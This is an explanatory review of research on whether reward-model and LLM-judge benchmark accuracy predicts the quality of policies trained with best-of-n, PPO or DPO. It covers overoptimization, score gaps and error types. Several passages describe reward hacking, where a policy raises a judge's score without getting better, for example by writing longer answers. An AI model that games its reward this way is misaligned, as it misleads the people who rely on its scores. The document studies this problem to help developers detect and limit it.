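The figures for Wen and Ma are rank correlations, and the others are ordinary (Pearson) correlations. The 0.72 comes from the scores Malik and colleagues published for each of the 17 judges. Much of the spread in the last column has to do with which judges each study included.

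### How the choice of judges changes the correlation

The PPO experiment with RewardBench 2 shows this most clearly. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not on preferences. It averaged 54.1 on the nine benchmarks before PPO. The table shows five of the 17 judges.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | After best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9% | 56.4 | 54.5 |
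| Built on the policy's own starting model | 67.9% | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| The same, trained for three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8% | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| The same, trained on swapped labels | 21.9% | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| The same, trained on swapped labels with another learning rate | 6.1% | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The judge with the highest score on RewardBench 2 was also the best of the 17 at selecting answers, but PPO with this judge barely improved the policy. The resulting policy was only as good as the one trained with a judge that had learned from swapped labels and scored below chance. The second and third judges in the table differ by 18 points of accuracy, but the policies trained with them were equally good.

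The overall correlation for PPO is still 0.72 because the three judges trained on swapped labels have both low accuracy and poor results. Leaving them out reverses its sign:

| Judges included | Correlation for best-of-16 | Correlation for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the three trained on swapped labels | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine that also match the policy and its training prompts | 0.72 | −0.26 |

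The nine judges in the last row scored between 49.8% and 68.7% on RewardBench 2, and their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The −0.26 correlation is therefore based on policy differences of about one point, which could easily be noise. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy roughly predicts PPO results for low-scoring judges, and that the results level off for any decent judge.

This plateau may have come from something else in the setup, such as the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, that kept the average from rising much above 60 with any judge. It therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 50% accuracy is good enough for training. The team also reported the best checkpoint of each training run, so a policy that improved and then deteriorated would look as good as one that kept its gains.

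A wide range of judges raises a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. If the correlation is *r* in one group of judges, and accuracy varies only *k* times as much in another, the usual correction gives

$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}$$

If the judges' accuracy scores had a third of the spread, the correlation would fall from *r* = 0.87 to about 0.51. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes a linear relationship with equal scatter throughout, which the plateau in PPO contradicts. Developers usually choose among a few good judges with similar scores, so the correlation across 113 judges of every quality overstates how much accuracy will help them choose.

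In small studies, a single judge can determine the result. Lai and colleagues began by comparing two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example). They trained the same policy with each judge, and in both cases the judge's scores rose steadily during training. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on independent benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B improved on them at first and then collapsed.

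| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Policy's benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to give correct verdicts | 72.9% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with R-Align | 73.1% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained to give correct verdicts | 75.5% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | collapsed during training |

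Over all seven judges, the correlation between accuracy and the policy's average was 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on a set of arena votes. Without RRM-32B, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65. So accuracy predicted the results fairly well for the six related judges, but it didn't predict the one failure, RRM-32B, which matters a great deal to a developer. That failure may have been less drastic than it sounds. The published correlations imply that the team used an average of about 54.8 for this policy, slightly above its starting point, so either the collapse mostly undid earlier gains or the calculation used an earlier checkpoint.

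Personalized RewardBench also has one judge that doesn't fit the pattern between accuracy and optimization results. The table below lists its six judges, with accuracy averaged over the benchmark's three subject areas. The other two columns show how well the answers met the user's personal criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting policy scored 0.14.

| Judge | Accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
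| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The least accurate judge was barely better than chance, yet it gave the second-best results with both best-of-16 and PPO. Without it, the rank correlation between accuracy and results would rise from 0.26 to 0.70 for best-of-16 and from 0.37 to 0.90 for PPO.

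Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe accuracy on their benchmark as a faithful predictor. They emphasize a different measure, NDCG, which gives most of the weight to the top of the ranking. Their benchmark scores 0.92 on it for best-of-16, but a random ordering of six judges would score about 0.70 on average, and identifying the best judge accounts for much of the rest. They also argue that the rankings are reliable because each accuracy figure is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. That many pairs makes each judge's accuracy fairly certain, but six judges are still a small sample.

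### Selecting answers is more predictable than training

Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both found that accuracy was more closely related to the results of best-of-n than to those of PPO. In best-of-n, the judge only chooses among answers that the policy would give anyway. PPO changes the policy, so the judge also has to score new kinds of answers correctly. A benchmark of ordinary answers may include few such answers.

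Another experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this explanation. They sorted answers by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results most closely when the test compared middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, which pushed the policy further, the most predictive test compared very good answers with middling ones. A judge for reinforcement learning therefore needs testing on answers at least as good as those the policy should produce.

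DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, is closer to best-of-n than to PPO in this respect. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each judge scored all 16. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and another picked at random became the rejected one. They then trained the policy on these pairs. Because the judge never scored answers from the changed policy, training could not find and reinforce new answers that the judge overrated. This may be one reason why accuracy predicted results well in their study, and they warn that algorithms such as PPO may require different qualities in a judge.

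The high correlation for best-of-16 also depends on using a policy that gives enough wrong answers for the judge's choice to matter. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, but too many of the 16 answers were correct, so they used the weaker Tulu model. With a stronger policy on the same tasks, a better judge would probably make less difference.

### Matching the judge to the policy and the prompts

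Five of the 17 judges in the PPO experiment with RewardBench 2 had high accuracy but trained worse policies than the nine on the plateau. Three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and their policies reached 54.5 to 56.4. The other two were built on a Tulu model but trained only on preference pairs whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, and their policies reached 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues reran PPO for the mismatched judges with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the gap remained. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring judge's training recipe to their own model instead of using the judge itself.

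That seems sensible for this setup, but the evidence for a general rule about model families is mixed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 come from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. Judges from unrelated families can still be useful, although they should be nearly useless if such a small mismatch did so much harm. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, InternLM2 7B trained a Qwen policy better than any other judge did. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the same judge improved a Llama policy, while a judge built on Llama-3.1-8B did not.

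In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also successfully used judges from one model family to train policies from another. They trained LLM judges from Gemma 3 12B in four ways and used each to train a Qwen policy for 100 steps. They then evaluated the policies on three tests. The first checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and in the other two an LLM judge compares answers.

| How the judge was trained | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
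|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge (starting policy) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdicts, plus consistency with human critiques (RC-GRPO) | 66.6% | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| Verdicts, plus a learned score for critiques (RM-NLHF) | 67.2% | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| Correct verdicts only | 67.4% | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| EnGRICH, which checks critiques point by point | 70.3% | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The most accurate judge produced the policy that scored best on all three tests, and the least accurate produced the worst. Accuracy can evidently predict policy quality well across families, at least for judges built on the same model. But four judges are a small sample, and three of them made the policy slightly worse at following precise instructions, which their accuracy would not have predicted.

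LLM judges may work better than reward models with a policy from another model family, because they compare answers in words. These studies did not test this directly. A direct test would train each type of judge from several base models and use every judge on several policies.

The evidence on prompts is clearer, at least for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each type of prompt. Accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other subjects. Scores on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 also predicted best-of-16 results on mathematics and coding particularly well. A developer who wants a better mathematics tutor should therefore give more weight to a judge's mathematics score than to its overall average.

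Even when accuracy and PPO results were both measured on mathematics, their correlation was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO updates a single policy on all the prompts, so different types of prompts influence one another during training. Accuracy also predicted PPO results less well when they reworded more of the test prompts. Rewording had less effect on how well accuracy predicted best-of-n results.

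In the same experiments, testing judges on answers from the policy they would be used on made no consistent difference to how well accuracy predicted the results of optimization. With these on-policy answers, the correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for RewardBench's original mix of answers. But all ten reward models came from the same language model and differed only in how many random errors their labels contained. Real judges also differ in what they systematically overrate, and the source of the answers may matter more for them.

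The quality of the test answers may explain the odd result in Personalized RewardBench. Its chosen and rejected answers are about equally good in general and differ mainly in whether they meet the user's personal criteria. But the policy was a very small model, with half a billion parameters, and its answers probably varied a lot in basic quality. A judge that recognized competent answers could improve such a policy even if it couldn't tell which of two competent answers a particular user would prefer.

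### Votes, benchmarks and gold rewards as the measure of success

Whether a judge looks good or bad depends on how the final policy is measured. Frick and colleagues chose the most direct measure of popularity, which was user votes. Over six days in September 2024, arena users cast 12,190 votes in contests between the nine trained policies and three unmodified Llama models.

The starting model scored 1178, and the nine policies scored between 1172 and 1216, with margins of error of about ten points. Training with four of the judges clearly improved the policy. Four other policies scored slightly below the starting model, but those differences could be due to chance. All nine judges were popular or high-scoring, so this was a harder test than one that includes deliberately bad judges.

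The team then compared these scores with twelve measures of each judge. Seven used 16,038 arena votes on answers from 20 other models, and five used questions with checkable answers. Accuracy on the arena votes best predicted the scores. The paper's headline correlation is 0.77, and the correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 when the team gave most weight to the categories of prompt where a judge did worst. The team suggests that a policy can exploit a judge's weakness in any one category during training.

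Both figures are less certain than they look. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The team also looked at many combinations of measures and categories, and the highest of many noisy correlations will usually be too high. One judge again has a large influence. For average accuracy on the checkable questions, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.60 with the arena results, but only 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, the judge that trained the most popular policy. (Members of the team had helped build Athene, although the voters couldn't have known which policies it had trained.)

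Arena votes provided both the test labels and the final scores, and most of the training prompts also came from the arena. This is a fair test for a developer who wants a popular chatbot. But as with the thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update, a preference for a trait such as length would affect both the labels and the scores, so accuracy could predict success even if the answers became no more helpful. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for style, the correlations with the arena-based measures fell slightly, while the correlations with the checkable questions did not change.

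Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the votes. But Malik and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between scores on a correctness benchmark and best-of-16 results, though most of their tasks had checkable answers. Accuracy seems to predict success best when the labels and the final measure favor the same qualities.

Frick and colleagues compared each judge's ranking of the 20 models with the voters' ranking. The agreement between the rankings had nearly zero correlation with the final scores of the policies trained using the judges. Errors that cancel out in such a ranking still affect training, because a policy learns from every pair its judge labels.

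A gold reward makes success easy to measure, but it may make accuracy look like a better predictor than it is. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward and the judges differed only in random label errors, so they probably favored mostly the same qualities in answers. If all ten overrated long answers, longer answers would count as an improvement under the gold reward.

Automatic measures of success also have limits. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counseling conversations, scores best-of-n answers by how closely their text matches real counselors' replies, but a good reply to someone in distress need not resemble the counselor's. It reports that these scores have a rank correlation of 0.70 with its own accuracy scores and 0.63 with RewardBench 2's. With about nine judges, that difference is far too small to favor either benchmark.

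### Measures that may predict better

Testing judges on more than two answers per prompt is a simple improvement. Five answers contain ten pairs, so they show more of how a judge would rank a policy's output. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, using five answers instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and the results of optimization from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The best alternative measure of agreement between the judge's ranking and the reference ranking reached 0.68 and 0.69.

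The gains are small, and people have to label the extra answers. For the same total number of answers, adding answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. For the same number of human comparisons, adding answers per prompt helped with best-of-n, though less as the number of answers grew, and gave no significant advantage with PPO.

Lai and colleagues propose a larger change, checking a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but gives the reply's bulleted list as its reason. The team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of replies and check whether the judge's explanation contained the same decisive points. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

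Counting a verdict as correct only if it also passed the check raised the correlation with the policy's results from 0.22–0.38 to 0.92–0.96. Part of this improvement again comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.81–0.92 for the stricter measure and 0.65–0.81 for ordinary accuracy. The stricter measure is still better on all three benchmarks, but the advantage is smaller and is based on six judges, two of which the team had trained to pass this kind of check.

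Training a judge only to give correct verdicts can make its explanations worse. On HelpSteer3, such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts whose explanations failed the check rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained with this judge had only a slightly higher average score, 59.4 instead of 59.1. R-Align, which rewards the judge only if both the verdict and the explanation are right, reduced the failures to 29.2% and raised the policy's average to 61.7.

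The check has weaknesses. Two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge, and a judge's written explanation may not describe what determined its verdict. It also doesn't work on ordinary reward models, which give only a number. For these models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by how much it would harm training. These versions usually predict a policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, although the correlation can still be weak.

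## Why equally accurate judges train different models

Accuracy doesn't depend on which pairs a judge gets wrong or how far apart its scores are, but both affect what a policy learns. Neither would matter much for best-of-n if the judge's errors were random, so random errors are a useful case to start with.

### Random noise in the scores

Suppose a judge's score for each answer is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Wen and colleagues used this model to work out how accuracy should relate to the results of optimization. They solved it numerically, but there is also a short exact solution. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the gold reward, then

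$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Answers with high scores are partly good and partly lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a gain in the judge's score is real:

$$\frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in score}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})} = \rho^2$$

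| Accuracy | Correlation ρ | Real share of the score gain, ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 21% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

The score from a judge with 75% accuracy therefore rises twice as much as the gold reward. The judge is still useful, because best-of-n with a noisy judge achieves a fraction ρ of a perfect judge's gain. With 16 answers to choose from, a perfect judge would raise the gold reward by about 1.77 standard deviations. The 75% judge would raise it by 1.25, while its own score would rise by 2.5 on the same scale.

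If this model were right, equally accurate judges would give equally good results, and choosing higher scores would never lower the average gold reward. Wen and colleagues compared these predictions with their best-of-n experiments, which sampled up to 1,280 answers per prompt, and found outliers. When the gold reward was the reward model trained on unaltered labels, optimizing with the other judges caused almost no decline. When the gold reward was a model trained with 15% of labels swapped, it declined noticeably with nearly every judge, including some with accuracy similar to that of judges in the first group. The reward models differed only in random label errors, but these evidently didn't produce purely random errors in the scores.

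Selecting for high scores also selects for whatever the judge overrates, so a small error can do more damage the harder a developer optimizes. Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 is worthless and gets the highest score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the judge's accuracy is 99.8%. When it picks the best of 16 answers, it chooses a worthless one 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 answers to choose from, it does so 63% of the time, and with 4,096, 98%.

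### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, and its score served as the known gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and used them to optimize a policy. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell.

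They described the gold reward as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly overoptimization reduces them. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

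Larger reward models generally reached a higher gold reward. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size, so the models differed only in β. A short training run might therefore not show which judge will hold up in a longer one.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs resist overoptimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. This somewhat supports using simple test scores. But the reward models in that comparison had the same architecture and learned from the same gold reward, so they probably had similar weaknesses, which may not be true of judges from different developers.

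*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compared reward models of several sizes and found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy. The reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, much as the planted formatting bias led to more bold text. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable.

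Later work found overoptimization in other kinds of training too. DPO trains no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also describes how DPO policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, change with *d*. A quadratic in *d* fits about as well, so the evidence for Gao's exact formula is weak. Correcting for length did not stop win rates from declining. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a judge that reasons more does not necessarily resist exploitation better.

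*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The pattern depends on how the judge's errors relate to the answers that optimization favors.

How far a developer can usefully optimize also depends on how much preference data the judge learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from an idealized model with normally distributed rewards. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

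$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, moving the policy further brings no benefit, because the comparisons contain too little information to guide it. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log *M* by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest judge, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward that best-of-n achieved, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy. In their reinforcement learning test, they only reweighted answers that the starting policy had already given.

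### Score gaps and training speed

Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each possible answer, training changes the logit of answer *y* at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where π(*y*) is the answer's current probability and *r̄* is the average score of the policy's answers. If two answers are equally likely and score 1 and −1, their logits move at rates of 0.5 and −0.5. If they score 0.1 and −0.1, the order is the same but the policy learns ten times more slowly.

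Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by reward variance, the variance of a judge's scores over answers sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared gap between two such answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the gold reward by a given amount is at least

$$\text{constant} \times (\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof shows that a low variance makes the gradient small and that the gradient can't grow quickly during training. Because the result is a lower bound, it doesn't guarantee that a judge with high variance will train a policy quickly.

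One judge could order every answer correctly but give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. Another could score one good answer far above the rest and rank all the others backwards. With 100 possible answers, the second judge would be at most 2% accurate, but training with it could improve the policy much faster because it strongly rewards one good answer.

Razin and colleagues tested a milder version of this contrast, with ArmoRM as the gold reward and Pythia-2.8B as the policy. They trained five judges on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of training prompts paired with the policy's own answers rather than answers from other models. They made a sixth judge by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They also put all the scores on a common scale.

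| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

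The perfectly accurate judge with small gaps between its scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate judges did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, the policy also improved faster with an imperfect judge than with the gold reward, ArmoRM. ArmoRM was not designed to train policies slowly, so evidently an ordinary reward model can also do so.

After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold reward, while accuracy had negative correlations. The artificial judge contributes to those negative correlations because it was perfectly accurate but led to slow progress. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five trained judges in the same order, so we can't tell from those five which of the two mattered. The evidence that variance matters separately from accuracy comes mainly from the artificial judge,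 the gold reward and the theorem.

Multiplying all of a judge's scores by ten is unlikely to help much, even though it would multiply the variance by 100. A developer estimates the gradient from a limited sample of answers, and larger scores also amplify the noise in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the pattern. They suggest instead training reward models to leave larger gaps between good and bad answers.

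Best-of-*n* doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. It selects the top-scoring answer whether that answer leads by 0.001 or by 10. A perfectly accurate judge therefore always picks the best of the *n* answers.

### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

The table also shows that a benchmark of other models' answers can be misleading. Of the five trained judges, the one most accurate on those answers (76.2%) is the least accurate on the policy's own answers (58.7%). Razin and colleagues found that judges with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking, where the policy gets higher scores from the judge without improving.

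Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that on-policy test answers did not consistently improve predictions. Their judges differed only in random label errors, so a worse judge was probably worse on every model's answers. Razin and colleagues' judges were trained on different kinds of answers, as public reward models are, so each was better on the kind it was trained on more. Razin and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to a developer choosing among public reward models.

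The best judge can also depend on the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The judge that produced the largest gain in gold reward varied by policy and was not always the most accurate one, even when the team measured accuracy on the policy's own answers. A judge may give one model's answers clearly different scores but another's nearly equal scores, so no single leaderboard can identify the best judge for every policy.

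### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Where a judge makes errors also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* classifies errors by their effect on training. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt, and the policy has three possible answers. An excellent answer removes the stain, a decent one fades it, and a bad one makes it permanent. Their gold rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, and the policy initially gives them 2%, 38% and 60% of the time.

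| Judge | Excellent | Decent | Bad | Pairs ranked correctly | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 | 3 of 3 | decent answer first, excellent one much later |
| Overrates the bad answer greatly | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 of 3 | bad answer |
| Overrates the bad answer less | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 of 3 | bad answer first, excellent one much later |
| Underrates the decent answer | 1 | −1.1 | −1 | 2 of 3 | excellent answer directly |

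The judge that scores the bad answer 1.2 makes the most familiar kind of harmful error, because the policy learns to give the worst answer. Scoring the bad answer 0.9 is also harmful, even though the excellent answer still ranks first. The bad answer is so common at the start that its logit initially rises eight times as fast as the excellent answer's, and the policy can get stuck giving it for a long time.

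Underrating the decent answer is a beneficial error. With the gold reward, the decent answer's logit initially rises 16 times as fast as the excellent one's, because the decent answer is much more common. Once the policy gives the decent answer almost every time, it rarely produces anything else to learn from. A judge that scores the decent answer −1.1 prevents this, and only the excellent answer gains.

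The last two judges in the table rank the answers in the same order, so they have the same accuracy on any set of pairs made from them. Best-of-n would also select the same answer with either judge. If a sample didn't include the excellent answer, both would pick an answer that ruins the shirt over one that fades the stain. This ranking error helps in reinforcement learning but does harm in best-of-n.

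For a benign error, suppose instead that the three answers have gold rewards of 1, −0.8 and −1 and starting probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. If a judge swaps the scores of the two bad answers, it again ranks two of the three pairs correctly. But both scores are below the policy's average score of −0.32, so training makes both answers less likely, whichever one the judge ranks higher.

An error on a very rare answer is also benign, because the policy hardly ever gives that answer. If the bad answer about the shirt started with a probability of one in a billion, a score of 1.2 would have almost no effect in a training run of ordinary length. The guarantee in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* requires the answer to be rarer the longer training runs, so an overrated answer that is harmless in a short run may become the policy's usual answer in a long one.

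The proof that underrating a decent answer helps assumes a single prompt and answers with nothing in common. Real answers share words and ideas, so making a decent answer more likely may also make a similar excellent one more likely. Underrating the decent answer could then make the excellent one harder to learn.

An experiment suggests that training sometimes, but not always, draws language models toward mediocre answers. Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half credit for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one. In those cases, rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach the model both. In some other cases, half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

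### Harm-aware accuracy

These ideas lead to a version of accuracy that ignores some errors. Harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if

$$r(x,y_r) < \max\{\, r(x,y_c),\ \bar r(x) \,\}$$

where *y_c* is the chosen answer, *y_r* the rejected one, and *r̄*(*x*) the average score the judge gives the policy's own answers to that prompt. A judge therefore loses credit only if it scores the rejected answer at least as high as both the chosen answer and the policy's average.

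In the shirt example, the two judges have the same ranking accuracy but different results on this measure. The judge that scores the bad answer 0.9 still gets two in three right, because 0.9 is above its average of 0.864. The judge that underrates the decent answer gets all three right, because it scores the bad answer −1, just below its average of −0.998.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tested harm-aware accuracy on 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. The team used each one to train four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the judge with the highest harm-aware accuracy also generally lost less of the possible improvement than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to answer pairs the policy was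 likely to produce did not consistently help.

Still, every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 judges, a correlation of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. Results were similar with another gold reward, other prompts, and a GPT model judging the final answers. These correlations are much lower than the highest ones between benchmark scores and the performance of trained policies, though some of those are high largely because deliberately bad judges were included.

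Harm-aware accuracy can also count serious mistakes as correct. If a judge scores both an excellent answer and a bad one below the policy's average, it gets credit for the pair, even though training will make the excellent answer less likely. A judge that scored the policy's own answers above every rejected answer in the test would get 100%, regardless of its other preferences. The measure therefore can't replace a test of whether the judge recognizes good answers.

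### What accuracy still buys

An accurate judge is harder to exploit. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward often rose faster at first with imperfect judges, but in longer runs it leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. High reward variance was not enough without accuracy. RM-Gemma-2B, the public reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised the judge's own score the most, but the gold reward didn't rise correspondingly. In the main experiment, the average of reward variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in gold reward after one pass (0.94) than either did alone, though the sample of judges was very small.

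Accuracy also brings more improvement for each unit of drift from the starting policy. In the Gaussian noise model, the smallest KL divergence that raises the gold reward by *g* standard deviations is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{g^2}{2\rho^2}$$

A policy trained with a perfect judge needs a divergence of 0.5 to gain one standard deviation. With a judge that is 90% accurate it needs 0.55, with 75% it needs 1.0, and with 65% it needs 2.4. Razin and colleagues found the same tendency in their experiments. Among policies that reached the same gold reward, those trained with more accurate judges had usually moved less from the starting model. Less drift helps a policy keep the abilities it learned before RLHF, so a slower but more accurate judge can be worth the extra training time.
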